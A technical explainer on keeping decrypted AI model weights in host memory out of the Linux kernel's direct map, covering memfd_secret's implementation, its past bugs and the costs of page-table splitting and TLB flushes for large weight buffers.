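# Hiding model weights in host memory from the Linux kernel: memfd_secret and address-space isolation

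## Why the kernel can read every page, and where weights sit in host memory

A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, and anyone with a complete copy of them can run the model. To run the model, an operator loads the weights from storage into the memory of a GPU, the processor that does the arithmetic. On most servers, the weights pass through the host computer's main memory on the way. Linux normally gives its kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, permanent access to all of this memory, no matter which program is using it. A bug in the kernel or a flaw in the CPU can therefore expose weights in a program's private memory.

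Linux developers have worked on several ways to limit this access. The system call memfd_secret gives a program memory that the kernel does not keep mapped, a related technique covers the memory of virtual machines, and address-space isolation runs much of the kernel with sensitive memory unmapped. How well each of these protects model weights depends on how the kernel reaches memory and where the weights sit in readable form during loading.

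### Virtual memory and page tables

A running program, or process, reads and writes memory only through virtual addresses. The processor translates each virtual address into a physical address, the location of the data in RAM. The Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview* describes physical memory as a set of fixed-size pages, whose size depends on the processor; on x86 servers the basic size is 4 KB. The kernel keeps a separate set of translations for each process, so two processes can use the same virtual address and reach different pages. A process cannot address a page for which the kernel has given it no translation.

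Page tables hold these translations. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables*, Linux arranges them in a hierarchy of up to five levels. A processor register points to the top table. The highest bits of the virtual address select an entry there, which points to a table one level down. The next bits select an entry in that table, and so on until an entry gives the physical page. The lowest bits give the position inside the page. Entries also carry permission bits, which can make a page read-only or reserve it for the kernel. If the processor finds no usable entry, it raises a page fault, which suspends the program and runs a kernel routine. That routine either supplies the missing page or, if the program had no right to the address, sends a signal that usually ends the program.

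Walking through all these tables takes several memory accesses, and memory is slow compared with the processor, so the processor caches recent translations in a small store called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). A model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each has 140 GB of weights. In 4 KB pages, those weights need about 34 million translations, far more than the TLB can hold. To reduce the number, x86 processors let a higher-level table entry point directly to a 2 MB or 1 GB block, known as a huge page. The same weights then need about 67,000 translations with 2 MB pages, or 131 with 1 GB pages.

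When the kernel deletes an entry from a page table, any copy cached in a TLB remains, and the processor can keep using that stale copy until the kernel flushes it. Each core has its own TLB, so a mapping is certain to be gone only after every core that might have cached it has flushed it.

### The direct map

The kernel runs on virtual addresses too and needs translations of its own. On x86-64 machines with four levels of page tables, the lowest 128 TB of addresses belong to the current process and differ from one process to the next, while the addresses at the top belong to the kernel and are the same for all processes. The address layout in the Linux kernel documentation's *Memory Management* reserves 64 TB of the kernel's part for a "direct mapping of all physical memory" (32 PB with five levels). This range is the direct map, and finding a page in it takes one addition:

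virtual address = start of the direct map + physical address

If the direct map starts at the hexadecimal address ffff888000000000, the page at physical address 100000000 (the 4 GB mark) is at virtual address ffff888100000000. Many kernels shift the start by a random amount at boot, but the virtual address is still the start plus the physical address.

A page of weights therefore has two virtual addresses. One is in the part of the address space that belongs to the process that loaded the weights. The other is in the direct map, where the permission bits block access from ordinary programs but allow it from kernel code, regardless of what that code is doing or on whose behalf.

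Linux could not always keep all of a machine's RAM permanently mapped. Zijlstra's *High Memory Handling* explains that on 32-bit x86 machines the kernel usually had 1 GB of addresses to itself and could permanently map only about 896 MB of RAM. To access anything beyond that, it had to create a temporary mapping and remove it after use. A 64-bit address space is large enough for all the RAM in the machine, so on 64-bit systems the functions that once created temporary mappings just return the page's address in the direct map.

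The kernel constantly needs the contents of other programs' pages for routine work. LWN.net, a news site for Linux developers, listed several examples in its *Leading items* (2026), in a report on a session at a kernel developers' summit. They include zeroing pages and handling system calls that read files. Before the kernel gives a page to a process, it overwrites the last owner's data with zeros. It does this through the direct map because the new owner has no mapping of the page yet. When a process calls read(), the kernel copies data into the process's buffer from the page cache, which keeps file contents recently read from disk in RAM. The kernel accesses the page cache through the direct map, and does the same when write() copies data in the other direction.

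The kernel also uses the direct map for copy-on-write, which lets two processes share one physical page until one of them writes to it. This saves memory when, for example, a process starts a duplicate of itself. At the first write, the processor raises a page fault. The kernel then allocates a new page, copies the old contents into it and points the writer's page table at the copy. To do this, it needs to read one page and write another, and the direct map already has an address for both.

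The kernel could build a temporary mapping for each of these jobs, as it did on 32-bit machines, but this is slow and awkward. Jackman (2026), in *[PATCH v2 20/22] mm/page_alloc*, a proposed change to the kernel's page allocator, explains that the kernel cannot simply put a missing page back into the direct map just to zero it, because that would generally require allocating new page tables. Removing the mapping afterwards would also require a TLB flush across cores, which the allocator often cannot request.

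*More efficient removal of pages from the direct map* (Corbet, 2026) attributes the direct map's convenience and its danger to the same property. Any kernel code can reach any page without preparation, so a mistake in any kernel code can also reach any page. The kernel has no standing need to read model weights, which are in the direct map because everything in host memory is.

### The path of the weights from storage to the GPU

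Operators can encrypt weights in storage, but the GPU computes on plaintext, so something has to decrypt them before use. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an encrypted file format that extends Safetensors, a widely used format for publishing weights. It encrypts each tensor (one array of weights, such as a single matrix in a layer) under its own random key, and encrypts those keys under a master key. The file's header, which contains the names and shapes of the tensors, stays readable, and a digital signature protects it from tampering. When the model is loaded, ordinary software on the host obtains the key it needs, for instance from a key broker (a remote server that releases keys only when a stated policy allows it), and then decrypts the tensors.

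This works with existing inference engines, the programs that run a model and answer requests, such as vLLM. Tensorizer, an older tool from the cloud company CoreWeave, likewise encrypts the weights but leaves the names, shapes and sizes of tensors unencrypted. vLLM's *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer* lists encryption as a supported feature. Zhu, Li and colleagues assume an attacker who has the entire file but none of the keys. That is a reasonable model of theft from storage or in transit, but it doesn't cover what happens in the memory of a machine that has the keys.

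Suppose the 140 GB model arrives in such a file. When the serving process, which runs the inference engine, reads the file, the kernel copies it from disk into the page cache. At this point host memory holds only ciphertext. (With full-disk encryption, the kernel decrypts each block as it comes off the disk, so the page cache already contains plaintext.) The serving process then decrypts the tensors into its own memory, and from then on RAM holds both the plaintext and the keys. A thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the 256-bit master key, which is 32 bytes long.

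The GPU reads the plaintext from host memory itself, by direct memory access (DMA), while the processor does other work. Miller, Henderson and Jelinek's *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, the kernel's instructions for driver writers, explains that DMA does not go through the processor's virtual memory system. The GPU therefore cannot use a virtual address from the serving process. The driver, the kernel code that operates the device, has to find the physical pages involved and give the GPU addresses it can use. On simple machines those are the physical addresses. Many others have an IOMMU, hardware between the device and memory that translates the device's addresses using its own tables. The kernel fills in those tables, and when the IOMMU enforces them, a device can reach only the memory they cover.

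A device address is valid only while the data stays where it is. The kernel routinely moves pages to assemble large contiguous blocks, and when memory runs short it writes idle pages to disk and reuses the space. If either happened during a transfer, the GPU would read the wrong data. Drivers prevent this by pinning the pages. They pass a range of the process's virtual addresses to the kernel function pin_user_pages (or the older get_user_pages, on which it is based), and the kernel looks up the physical pages and raises a count on each one. Each page then stays in place until the driver releases the pin. The Linux kernel documentation's *pin_user_pages() and related calls* distinguishes brief pins, such as those for a single disk transfer, from long-term pins for buffers that a device keeps using, and sets stricter conditions for long-term pins.

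The weights wait for this copy in host memory called the staging buffer. A loader can decrypt straight into pinned memory. If it decrypts into ordinary memory instead, the GPU's driver first copies the data through its own pinned buffer, as NVIDIA's *How to Optimize Data Transfers in CUDA C/C++* explains, so parts of the weights briefly exist twice in host memory. The staging buffer still holds the weights after the transfer. Linux normally zeroes a freed page when it next allocates that page, which can be some time later, so plaintext can outlast the load unless the loader overwrites it.

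| Step | Location of the weights | Plaintext in host memory? |
|---|---|---|
| File in storage | Disk or remote store | No |
| Kernel reads the file | Page cache | No, if the file itself is encrypted |
| Loader decrypts | Memory of the serving process | Yes, and the keys with it |
| Weights wait for the copy | Staging buffer | Yes |
| GPU reads by DMA | Staging buffer and GPU memory | Yes |
| Model serves requests | GPU memory | Only what the loader has not erased |

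The loader determines how much plaintext is in host memory at one time. With a separate key for each tensor, it could decrypt, copy and erase one tensor before starting the next, so host memory would never hold more than a small part of the model in plaintext. But small copies are slow. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed single transfers between GPUs in different servers and got 47 GB/s with 1 MB of data, against about 826 GB/s once a transfer exceeded roughly 2 GB. They attribute slow copies from host memory to the same splitting of data into small transfers. One of their test models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has a 149 GB checkpoint (the file set that holds its weights), close to the 140 GB example. On a server with four GPUs, the standard Safetensors loader took 30.8 seconds to load it from disk and 17.7 seconds when the files were already in RAM. The hardware could go much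 faster, since at the 185 GB/s per GPU that they measured between host and GPU, 140 GB divided among four GPUs would cross in about a fifth of a second.

FlashBoot, their own loader, gets near that speed by staging the weights in advance. An offline step writes them to disk in the exact byte order the GPU will use. When the service starts, a separate background process reads those files into shared host memory while the inference engine is still initialising. The engine then pins that memory and copies it to the GPUs in large pieces. The engine's share of this work takes about 0.4 seconds for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The weights are exposed for longer than that, because they are usable from the moment they leave the disk, and two processes have access to them. For the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with its 805 GB checkpoint, reading one whole copy from disk took around a minute.

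So all 140 GB could realistically sit in a staging buffer at once, for some seconds or perhaps a minute. This will also happen repeatedly. According to Zhu and colleagues, a service loads its weights when it first starts, when it adds replicas to meet demand, when a request arrives for a model it had removed to free capacity, and when it recovers from a failure. An operator who wants fast restarts has a reason to keep the staged copy in RAM between loads.

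Some machines need no copy. Integrated GPUs share memory with the processor, and some larger systems have a coherent link that lets the GPU read host memory directly. *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) describes a method for such machines in which a machine-learning framework uses the weight file's pages in the page cache as ordinary GPU-readable storage. The GPU then rereads the weights from host memory for every output token. Those pages must hold plaintext for as long as the model runs so that ordinary GPU code can use them.

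### Five attackers

People who might steal weights from host memory differ in what they control, so a defence against one may do nothing against another.

In the simplest case, the attacker runs an ordinary program that exploits a kernel bug, in a system call for example. The bug makes the kernel read from an address the attacker supplies and return the contents. The attacker controls only that address, and the kernel's own code runs unaltered. Such a bug can expose any physical page, because every page has an address in the direct map that the attacker can compute. If the kernel randomises the start of the direct map, the attacker has to find that address first.

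A transient-execution attack exploits the processor, so it can work even if the kernel has no ordinary bugs. To save time, processors predict what a program will do next and run instructions early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain, for instance in which data its caches hold. The attacker runs a program or a virtual machine on the same hardware as the victim and manipulates the predictions so that the processor reads secret data in instructions it will later undo. The attacker then works out what the data was by timing memory accesses. Corbet notes that these attacks can extract data from the kernel, an unrelated process or another virtual machine.

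An attacker who runs code in the kernel can call any kernel function and rewrite page tables, as well as read memory through the mappings that already exist. Root, the administrator's account, can load new code into the kernel on a conventionally configured system, so an insider with an administrator's password doesn't need to exploit a bug. Other attackers exploit one that corrupts kernel memory until the processor executes instructions of their choosing.

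If an attacker compromises the serving process, their code runs inside the program that decrypts the weights. It has the same page tables and keys as that program, and it can request anything from the kernel that the program could. The attacker may get in through the weight file itself. Older PyTorch files use Pickle, a Python format that can execute arbitrary code on loading. Safetensors was created to remove that risk, according to Zhu and colleagues' work on encrypted weight files. A flaw in the code that handles users' requests would also let the attacker in. If a separate process stages the weights, taking over that process gives the attacker the same plaintext.

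The last attacker controls a device or its driver, and through it the addresses that the device reads. The attacker may have replaced the firmware of a GPU or network card, or found a way to make a driver point a sound device at the wrong pages. DMA transfers don't go through the processor's page tables, so the attacker's access depends on which addresses the device uses and what the IOMMU's tables allow. Drivers run inside the kernel, so an attacker who can execute their own code in one has all the powers of an attacker in the kernel. A driver flaw that only misdirects a transfer gives the attacker less, because they still have to get the data back out of the device.

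## How memfd_secret removes pages from the direct map

The memfd_secret system call gives a program memory that has no entry in the direct map. Rapoport (2021) wrote it while at IBM, in a single 271-line source file, mm/secretmem.c. The call returns a file descriptor, the number a program uses to refer to an open file. This file has no name and stores nothing on disk. It consists of hidden pages that only processes with the descriptor can map.

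In Linux 6.19, a loader sets up a hidden buffer with three calls:

```
fd  = syscall(SYS_memfd_secret, O_CLOEXEC);
ftruncate(fd, size);
buf = mmap(NULL, size, PROT_READ | PROT_WRITE, MAP_SHARED, fd, 0);
```

According to Linux man-pages' *memfd_secret(2)*, the standard C library has no function for the first call, so the program has to invoke it by its system call number. None of the three calls allocates memory for the weights. The kernel allocates each page when the program first uses it.

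### Creating and mapping the file

The memfd_secret call fails if the administrator has switched the feature off, or if the kernel cannot change its direct map one page at a time. Otherwise the kernel creates an empty file and adds one to its count of such files. The call accepts only one option, O_CLOEXEC, which closes the file descriptor when the process replaces itself with another program. Without it, the new program inherits the descriptor and can map the weights.

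ftruncate sets the size of the file, and it works only once: after the size has changed from zero, the kernel rejects any further change. Many Linux files also let a program free a range in the middle. The kernel developers Balbir Singh and David Hildenbrand checked the code in 2026, while discussing a patch by Hubbard, in *mm/gup*, and concluded that these files allow neither. A loader therefore cannot give back a 140 GB buffer in pieces as it finishes with them. It has to keep all of it or drop the whole file.

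mmap then gives the file a range of the process's virtual addresses, on two conditions. The mapping has to be shared. A private mapping would use copy-on-write, so the process's first write to a page would go into a copy, and the copy would be an ordinary page in the direct map. The length also has to fit within RLIMIT_MEMLOCK, the limit on how much memory a process may lock into RAM. The kernel counts the full length here, before it has allocated a single page. The default limit in recent kernels is 8 MB, so an administrator has to raise it before a loader can hide a whole model.

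If both conditions hold, the kernel marks the range as locked and excludes it from core dumps, the files in which Linux saves the memory of a crashed program. Stoakes rewrote this step in 2026 but kept both conditions.

### The first access to a page

The process's page table has no entries for the new range yet, so the first access to each page raises a page fault. The kernel then runs a function called secretmem_fault, which works as follows:

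1. It checks that the address lies within the file's size and looks for a page that another thread or process has already created at that position. If there is one, it goes straight to the last step.
2. It allocates one 4 KB page filled with zeros. The kernel can zero the page in the usual way because the page still has its address in the direct map.
3. It marks the page's direct-map entry as not present. If the entry covers a 2 MB or 1 GB block, the kernel first splits the block into smaller entries, so that the neighbouring pages stay mapped.
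4. It records the page as part of the file and holds a lock on it, so that any other thread that wants the page has to wait.
5. It flushes the page's direct-map address from the TLBs.
6. It passes the page to the general fault-handling code, which adds an entry to the process's page table. The process then continues.

After the third step, a core may still have the old translation in its TLB. This is harmless because the page contains only zeros until the flush finishes and the process gets its own entry. A loader can write weights into the page only after that, when no stale translations remain.

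The kernel repeats this for every 4 KB page, about 34 million times for the 140 GB model. Developers have argued for years about how this affects performance.

### Use and release

From then on the process reads and writes the page with ordinary instructions, without involving the kernel. Other processes can share the page if they get the descriptor, which a child process inherits. In *mm*, the commit that added the call to Linux, Rapoport gives controlled sharing as one reason for building the feature around a file. This sharing would suit a design like FlashBoot's, in which one process stages the weights for the inference engine.

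When the last process has closed the descriptor and removed its mapping, the kernel frees the pages. It restores each 4 KB page's entry in the direct map before overwriting the page with zeros, because it needs an address to write to. While it clears the page, any remaining data is readable through the direct map.

That interval is very short, but kernel developers treat even short intervals as a risk. Hildenbrand wrote that other processors could expose the data during a brief remapping (discussion opened by ericonr, 2021, in *memfd_secret() in 5.14*). The kernel therefore never moves a hidden page, since it would have to map the page temporarily to copy it.

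A loader can keep weights out of the remapped pages by overwriting its buffer with zeros before it releases the file. A process can't do this if it crashes or if the kernel kills it for using too much memory, so the kernel briefly remaps pages that still contain weights. Roy's (2026) patch *mm*, which would move the hiding and remapping into the kernel's general page-cache code, still remaps pages before zeroing them.

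### Rules for hidden memory

Some ordinary operations fail on hidden pages or skip them:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Swapping to disk | Never happens, because the pages stay locked in RAM |
| Moving a page within RAM | Fails with a "busy" error |
| Saving a core dump | Leaves the pages out |
| Hibernating the machine | Fails while any memfd_secret file is open |
| read() or write() on the file itself | Fails, because the file supports neither |
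| Pinning | Fails with an error |

Hibernation would write the secrets to disk with the rest of RAM, so the kernel blocks it while any memfd_secret file is open. It checks only how many are open, so even an empty file prevents hibernation, though this hardly matters on a GPU server.

The kernel's refusal to pin hidden pages has the widest effect. Much kernel code pins a page to read or write it through the direct map, which would crash the kernel if the page were hidden. The kernel can pin a page in two ways, and it guards against hidden pages in both. The slower way checks the kernel's records of the process's address ranges and returns an error if the range belongs to a memfd_secret file. The faster way, which developers call GUP-fast, skips those records and reads the page tables directly, so it has to work out from the page itself which file the page belongs to.

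Refusing pins also blocks the usual ways for one process to read another's memory. The kernel's own test program covers several of them, and the results in the patch series *mm/secretmem* show that hidden pages withstand both process_vm_readv, which copies memory out of another process, and ptrace, the interface that debuggers use. (A debugger can still take control of the process and have it copy the data out itself.)

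A GPU driver may pin a page only to give its address to the GPU, which can read the page without the direct map. The kernel doesn't let drivers pin memfd_secret pages even for this purpose, so the usual way of copying from a staging buffer fails when the buffer is in memfd_secret memory.

Some system calls can still use hidden pages, although the Linux man-pages say that a program can't pass the pages' addresses to system calls because the kernel cannot access them. Rapoport's commit message says that the memory "remains accessible in the process context using uaccess primitives", the routines with which the kernel copies data to and from the process that made a system call. These routines use the process's own addresses, which still work because the processor is still using that process's page tables. An ordinary read() can therefore copy file contents from the page cache into a hidden buffer.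 Direct I/O, which bypasses the page cache, can't do this because it has to pin the buffer.

memfd_secret only partly prevents a program from accidentally passing a secret to the kernel for transmission, a protection that Rapoport and the man page both list. The protection holds for system calls that pin the buffer to avoid a copy. But if a bug makes the serving process call write() on a network connection with an address in the hidden buffer, the kernel can copy the weights into its own memory and send them.

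### Decrypting weights into hidden pages

Disks and network cards cannot write data directly into a hidden page, so an encrypted model must first go into ordinary memory. The loader then decrypts it into the hidden buffer.

A loader can create one memfd_secret file for the master key and another for the decrypted tensors. The key fits in one page, which is within even the default limit on locked memory. If the key comes from a key broker over an encrypted connection, the software that decrypts the reply should write the key directly into that page.

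Next, the loader reads the encrypted tensors into an ordinary buffer. The kernel can read both this buffer and the copy in the page cache, but they contain only ciphertext, so an attacker learns nothing new from them as long as the keys stay hidden. The loader then decrypts each tensor in its own code and writes the output to the hidden buffer.

Plaintext and keys can still end up outside the memfd_secret region. A decryption library may return its result in memory it allocated itself, which is in the direct map. It may also leave keys derived from the master key in its working memory. Processor registers are harder to control. During decryption they can contain parts of a key, and the kernel saves them in its own memory when it switches to another process.

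Full-disk encryption can't replace an encrypted file here, because it leaves plaintext in the page cache. Copying the weights to hidden pages doesn't remove that plaintext.

Because the file can't shrink, the loader does best to reuse a fairly small hidden buffer for one group of tensors after another. This also reduces the number of pages the kernel has to hide. Passing each group to the GPU is difficult because the driver normally has to pin the buffer first.

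### From proposal to default

Rapoport first proposed this kind of memory in 2019. The version that reached Linux added a new system call, memfd_secret, although Linux already had memfd_create for files in RAM. He explained in the commit message that the new call was meant to create more secure mappings, not just to give file access to memory, and that a separate call was easier for programmers to use than an extra option on memfd_create.

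Linus Torvalds had doubts about the patch when it reached him in July 2021. Rapoport replied that the feature was off by default and that RLIMIT_MEMLOCK limited how much memory a user could lock. The default did not reassure Torvalds (2021), in *mm*, because he expected people to turn the feature on without knowing the consequences. He was satisfied by the limit, which he had missed because the check is in the code for mmap and he had been reading the code that creates the file. He accepted the patch, though he suspected that administrators should at least get an explanation when a machine would not hibernate.

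Linux 5.14 included the call later that year. At first an administrator had to enable it at boot, because Rapoport was concerned that splitting large direct-map blocks would slow the kernel down. In 2023 he enabled it by default. His commit message cites a discussion at a meeting where developers concluded that the effect on the kernel's own memory accesses was negligible. The change took effect in Linux 6.5, and an administrator can still turn the call off.

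These decisions all assumed small amounts of hidden memory. Torvalds relied on the limit on locked memory, and so did Rapoport in 2023, when he argued that the feature would not break up much of the direct map. In the original commit, Rapoport had also written that immovable pages were no real problem under the default limits, but that large amounts would need more work later. Passwords and encryption keys fit within the default limit, but a staging buffer for a large model is thousands of times bigger than that limit.

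Engineers at Amazon tried memfd_secret on a larger scale, as memory for virtual machines. In March 2024 James Gowans described how they had booted a small Linux system on a modified version of Firecracker, a program that runs lightweight virtual machines. They had to change the kernel so that it no longer refused to pin memfd_secret pages, and they had to disable a clock feature. Gowans asked whether to continue with memfd_secret or build on guest_memfd, the Linux file type for virtual machine memory. Christopherson (2024), a developer at Google, strongly recommended guest_memfd in a reply, *Unmapping KVM Guest Memory from Host Kernel*, and predicted that the engineers would otherwise be "fighting memfd_secret all the way". One reason was that memfd_secret deliberately works in 4 KB pages.

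### Bugs in the implementation

Gowans had also noticed that hidden memory seemed to work for a virtual machine without any change to the pinning code, if the process had already touched the pages. Christopherson replied that the kernel should have rejected this, and suspected a bug in the fast path for pinning pages.

Less than three weeks later, Hildenbrand (2024), in *mm/secretmem*, fixed a fault of this kind, possibly the same one. To save time, the check on the fast route had first looked for a flag that marks pages on the kernel's list of reclaimable memory, and had treated any page without the flag as ordinary. But the kernel adds new pages to that list in batches, so a page that a process had only just touched often didn't have the flag yet, and the check let the pin through.

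The test in the *mm/secretmem* series uses vmsplice, a system call that attaches a process's pages to a pipe without copying them. Before the fix, vmsplice failed on a hidden page that had existed for a while but succeeded on a fresh one. After the fix, it failed on both.

Hildenbrand fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-35872, by removing the shortcut, which had been there since the first version of memfd_secret in 2021. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-35872 kernel* (2024) lists the corrected releases as 5.15.154, 6.1.85, 6.6.26, 6.8.5 and 6.9.

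When kernel code pinned a fresh hidden page and then tried to read it through the direct map, the kernel crashed because the page's entry there was missing. The data stayed secret, but a driver that only passed the page's address to a device would not have needed that entry, so the device could have read the page.

The check has also slowed down drivers that never use hidden memory. Hubbard, an engineer at NVIDIA, reported in April 2026 that it was sending some pages down the slower route when drivers had allocated them and mapped them into a process. It did this because the pages belong to no file, although a hidden page always belongs to one. Popple (2026), in *mm/gup*, wrote in June that the slowdown had led to bug reports and asked for the fix in older kernels too. Hildenbrand approved Hubbard's patch the next day.

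The second security flaw was in secretmem_fault. If two threads touched the same unallocated page at once, each could allocate a page and remove it from the direct map, but only one could add its page to the file. The other thread freed its page before restoring the direct-map entry. If the kernel gave that page to another task in between, accessing it through the direct map would crash the kernel.

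*Oops in secretmem_fault()* (Google Big Sleep, 2025), a report from Google's AI system for finding software flaws, described the problem on October 30, 2025. An ordinary user could trigger it. The reporters reproduced it on kernel versions from 5.15 to 6.17, using test kernels with added delays to make the timing easier to hit. In the crash they published, the page had gone to a disk driver, and the whole kernel stopped. The next day, Yang (2025) posted a fix, *mm/secretmem*, that swaps the two operations.

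Google's report states that the bug has no security impact, yet NVD's *CVE-2025-40272 Detail* records it as a vulnerability. The report's assessment is fair for weights, because the page that the losing thread frees has only ever held zeros. The bug still matters to the operator of a shared server, because any local user might be able to bring the machine down, especially since `memfd_secret` is on by default.

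Both crashes happened because much of the kernel assumes that every page has an address in the direct map. This assumption still causes problems, and in July 2026 Jackman (2026), in *mm/secretmem*, proposed a fix for a crash on machines with high memory, where the call tried to remove direct-map entries for pages that never had them.

A silent fault on some Arm machines was worse for secrecy. The kernel could not change single pages in its direct map on these machines, but the function meant to do so reported success anyway. A program could create a memfd_secret file, map it and fill it with secrets without any error, while every page stayed in the direct map. Patrick Roy fixed this in October 2024 by making memfd_secret return an error on such machines. According to his commit message, most Arm systems use settings under which the call had always worked. Rapoport's early versions had checked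 whether the kernel could change single pages, but the check was lost in a later revision.

An operator therefore can't rely on a successful call alone on an Arm kernel from before that fix. The crashes point to a different weakness, in the software checks that block pinning. The hardware enforces the missing direct-map entry, but these checks are spread across several parts of the kernel, and a mistake in any of them can let a secret page be pinned.

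Roy's 2026 patch would replace the checks for memfd_secret with one general flag for any file whose pages are missing from the direct map. Every part of the kernel that now rejects memfd_secret files would reject all files with that flag, which would later include some guest_memfd files. The patch is part of a 26-patch series that Jackman posted in July 2026 (Jackman, 2026, *mm*). The series would also give the kernel a ready supply of pages that are already out of the direct map.

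## What hiding memory costs, and how the cost is being reduced

To hide a page, the kernel may have to split a large direct-map entry into small ones, which can slow its later access to all the memory the entry covered. It also has to flush the page's direct-map address from the TLB of every core. Measurements suggest that flushing adds much more overhead than splitting, at least when a program hides a lot of memory at once. Before these measurements, developers had worried mostly about splitting for years.

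### Splitting the direct map

To hide one 4 KB page inside a 2 MB direct-map entry, the kernel replaces the entry with a table of 512 smaller entries and marks one of them as not present. The other 511 pages stay reachable, but each now needs its own TLB entry, and the new table takes 4 KB of memory. Developers call this direct-map fragmentation.

How much of the direct map the kernel has to split depends on where the hidden pages lie. If the pages of a 1 GiB buffer are all adjacent, the kernel splits 512 entries of 2 MiB each, and the new tables take up 2 MiB. In the worst case, every page comes from a different 2 MiB block, so the kernel splits 512 GiB of the direct map and the new tables take up 1 GiB, as much as the buffer itself. The allocator tends to return neighbouring pages, so a real buffer should be much closer to the first case.

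The splits also remain after a program releases its hidden pages, because the kernel restores the pages' entries but leaves them small. In June 2026 Lance Yang proposed that the kernel try to rejoin the small entries into large ones whenever memfd_secret gives a page back.

Fear of fragmentation kept memfd_secret off by default for its first two years. Rapoport had also written an allocation flag, __GFP_UNMAPPED, to reduce fragmentation by taking hidden pages from an area set aside for them. He then looked for measurements to justify the flag and presented them at the 2023 summit for memory-management developers, where he said he no longer thought the problem was worth solving. LWN.net reported in its *Leading items* of May 2023 that, in his benchmarks, any improvement from reduced fragmentation was far smaller than the noise in the measurements.

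Vlastimil Babka, another memory-management developer, noted that all the published results came from AMD processors. Rapoport had also tried Intel machines, with similar results. He had tested the extreme case too, a direct map made entirely of 4 KB pages, and found a single-digit percentage slowdown. He attributed this to ordinary programs occupying most of the TLB, so that the kernel will probably miss on its own addresses whatever size the entries are. James Bottomley suggested that newer processors might hide much of the delay from a miss by working ahead speculatively. Large entries still seemed to help with memory that contains the kernel's own code, but a weight buffer contains only data.

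That was enough for Rapoport to switch memfd_secret on by default. Hansen (2024), in *Direct Map Removal for guest_memfd*, called the data interesting but thought the kernel was still "pretty far away" from not needing large mappings. *Direct map fragmentation* (Brodsky, 2026), the abstract of a session proposed for a developers' conference in October, reports that newer measurements on x86 and Arm "suggest a more nuanced picture", but gives no figures. Brodsky, who works at Arm, adds that developers should consider power consumption as well as speed.

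On a GPU server, fragmentation would mainly slow the kernel's own work, such as copying encrypted weights out of the page cache. The GPU's calculations don't use the direct map. If the single-digit figure holds on such machines, most operators could probably accept the slowdown.

### Flushing every core

On x86, a core that removes a direct-map entry normally has to interrupt the other cores and wait until each has dropped its stale copy, a process called a TLB shootdown. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *The TLB*, a core can drop the copy either by emptying its whole TLB or by removing translations one page at a time. Emptying the TLB is quick, but the core then has to look up unrelated translations again. Removing individual pages keeps those translations but takes longer when there are many pages to remove.

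The clearest measurements of the slowdown come from work on virtual machines. In September 2025 Roy reported that flushing made guest_memfd page faults take up to 40 times as long, and that the delay grew with the number of cores. Filling a guest's memory took five times as long. He proposed an option to skip the flush. The machine would still compute correctly, because the stale translation still points to the right physical page and the kernel just shouldn't use it for a while.

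Skipping the flush weakens the protection, as Roy acknowledged. An attacker could try to keep a stale translation in the TLB until the page's owner stores something sensitive there, and then make the processor read that data speculatively. The loader would then be decrypting weights into a page that looks hidden in the page tables but that one core can still reach through its old address.

The proposal met resistance, which Roy (2025) quotes in his reply in *KVM*. Hansen called it "a massive can of worms" and wanted to start with something simple, secure and predictable. Will Deacon did not want the option on 64-bit Arm at all. He argued that if the kernel bothers to remove the mapping, it should flush the TLB too. Hildenbrand could accept the option if it was documented and an administrator had to choose it deliberately. Roy was content with that, but he wanted the option in the same patch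 series because the feature was too slow for Firecracker to use with flushes.

Hildenbrand also suggested preparing a large range of memory in one operation and flushing once at the end. This doesn't suit Firecracker, which mostly allocates guest memory on demand because Amazon puts more virtual machines on a server than its RAM could hold if they all used their full allowance. Roy also pointed out that neighbouring pages in a guest_memfd file may be far apart in physical memory, so flushing one address range might not cover them. With 2 MB pages, the number of flushes would fall by a factor of 512, but not all of Amazon's Firecracker users can use them.

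Batching is easier for a weight loader because its buffer size is known in advance. The loader will fill every page, so preparing them all together wastes nothing. Roy later tried batched flushes with memfd_secret in a quick test that filled 2 GiB of memory, and performance was within 30% of that without flushing. The released version of memfd_secret doesn't batch its flushes.

### The arithmetic for a weight buffer

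The 140 GB model fills about 34 million 4 KB pages, each with its own page fault and flush, or about 67,000 2 MB pages. A 1 GiB buffer contains 262,144 of the small pages or 512 of the large ones.

To turn these counts into time, assume that a fault without a flush takes 0.5 microseconds. This figure is an assumption for illustration, not a measurement. Roy's worst case of 40 times as long then gives 20 microseconds with a flush. For a single thread that touches every small page once:

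| Buffer | 4 KB pages | At 0.5 µs per fault (assumed) | At 20 µs per fault (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GiB | 262,144 | 0.13 seconds | 5.2 seconds |
| 140 GB | 34.2 million | 17 seconds | 11 minutes |

The lower figure is probably too low, since it leaves out the work of changing the direct map. The higher one uses a penalty that Roy measured on guest_memfd and gave as a maximum, so the penalty could be much smaller on a machine with fewer cores. Several threads could handle the page faults in parallel, but each thread's TLB flushes would interrupt the others.

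The standard Safetensors loader took about 31 seconds to load a model of similar size from disk. If hiding the buffer took 11 minutes, it would take more than 20 times as long as the load itself. It would also wipe out the seconds that loaders like FlashBoot are designed to save.

Reusing a small hidden buffer avoids most of this overhead. With a 1 GiB buffer, the model would pass through in about 131 portions. The kernel hides the pages when the loader first touches them, and they stay hidden, so later portions cause no new faults. Hiding the pages then takes between 0.13 and 5.2 seconds for the whole model, on the same assumptions. This doesn't help an operator who wants to keep a complete decrypted copy in RAM for fast restarts. That would require a more efficient way for the kernel to hide pages in bulk.

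With one flush per 2 MB, the 140 GB buffer would need about 67,000 flushes. At the assumed 19.5 microseconds per flush, the flushes alone would take about 1.3 seconds, compared with 11 minutes with one flush per small page.

### A supply of pages that are already hidden

Jackman, an engineer at Google, wants to reach that ratio without asking programs to use large pages. His patches make the kernel's page allocator, the code that hands out physical memory, keep a supply of free pages that are already out of the direct map. Jackman calls TLB flushing the biggest challenge, and expects the supply to spread the overhead of flushing so widely that it almost disappears. The patches are meant first for guest_memfd and address-space isolation, which needs a similar supply of pages for its restricted page tables.

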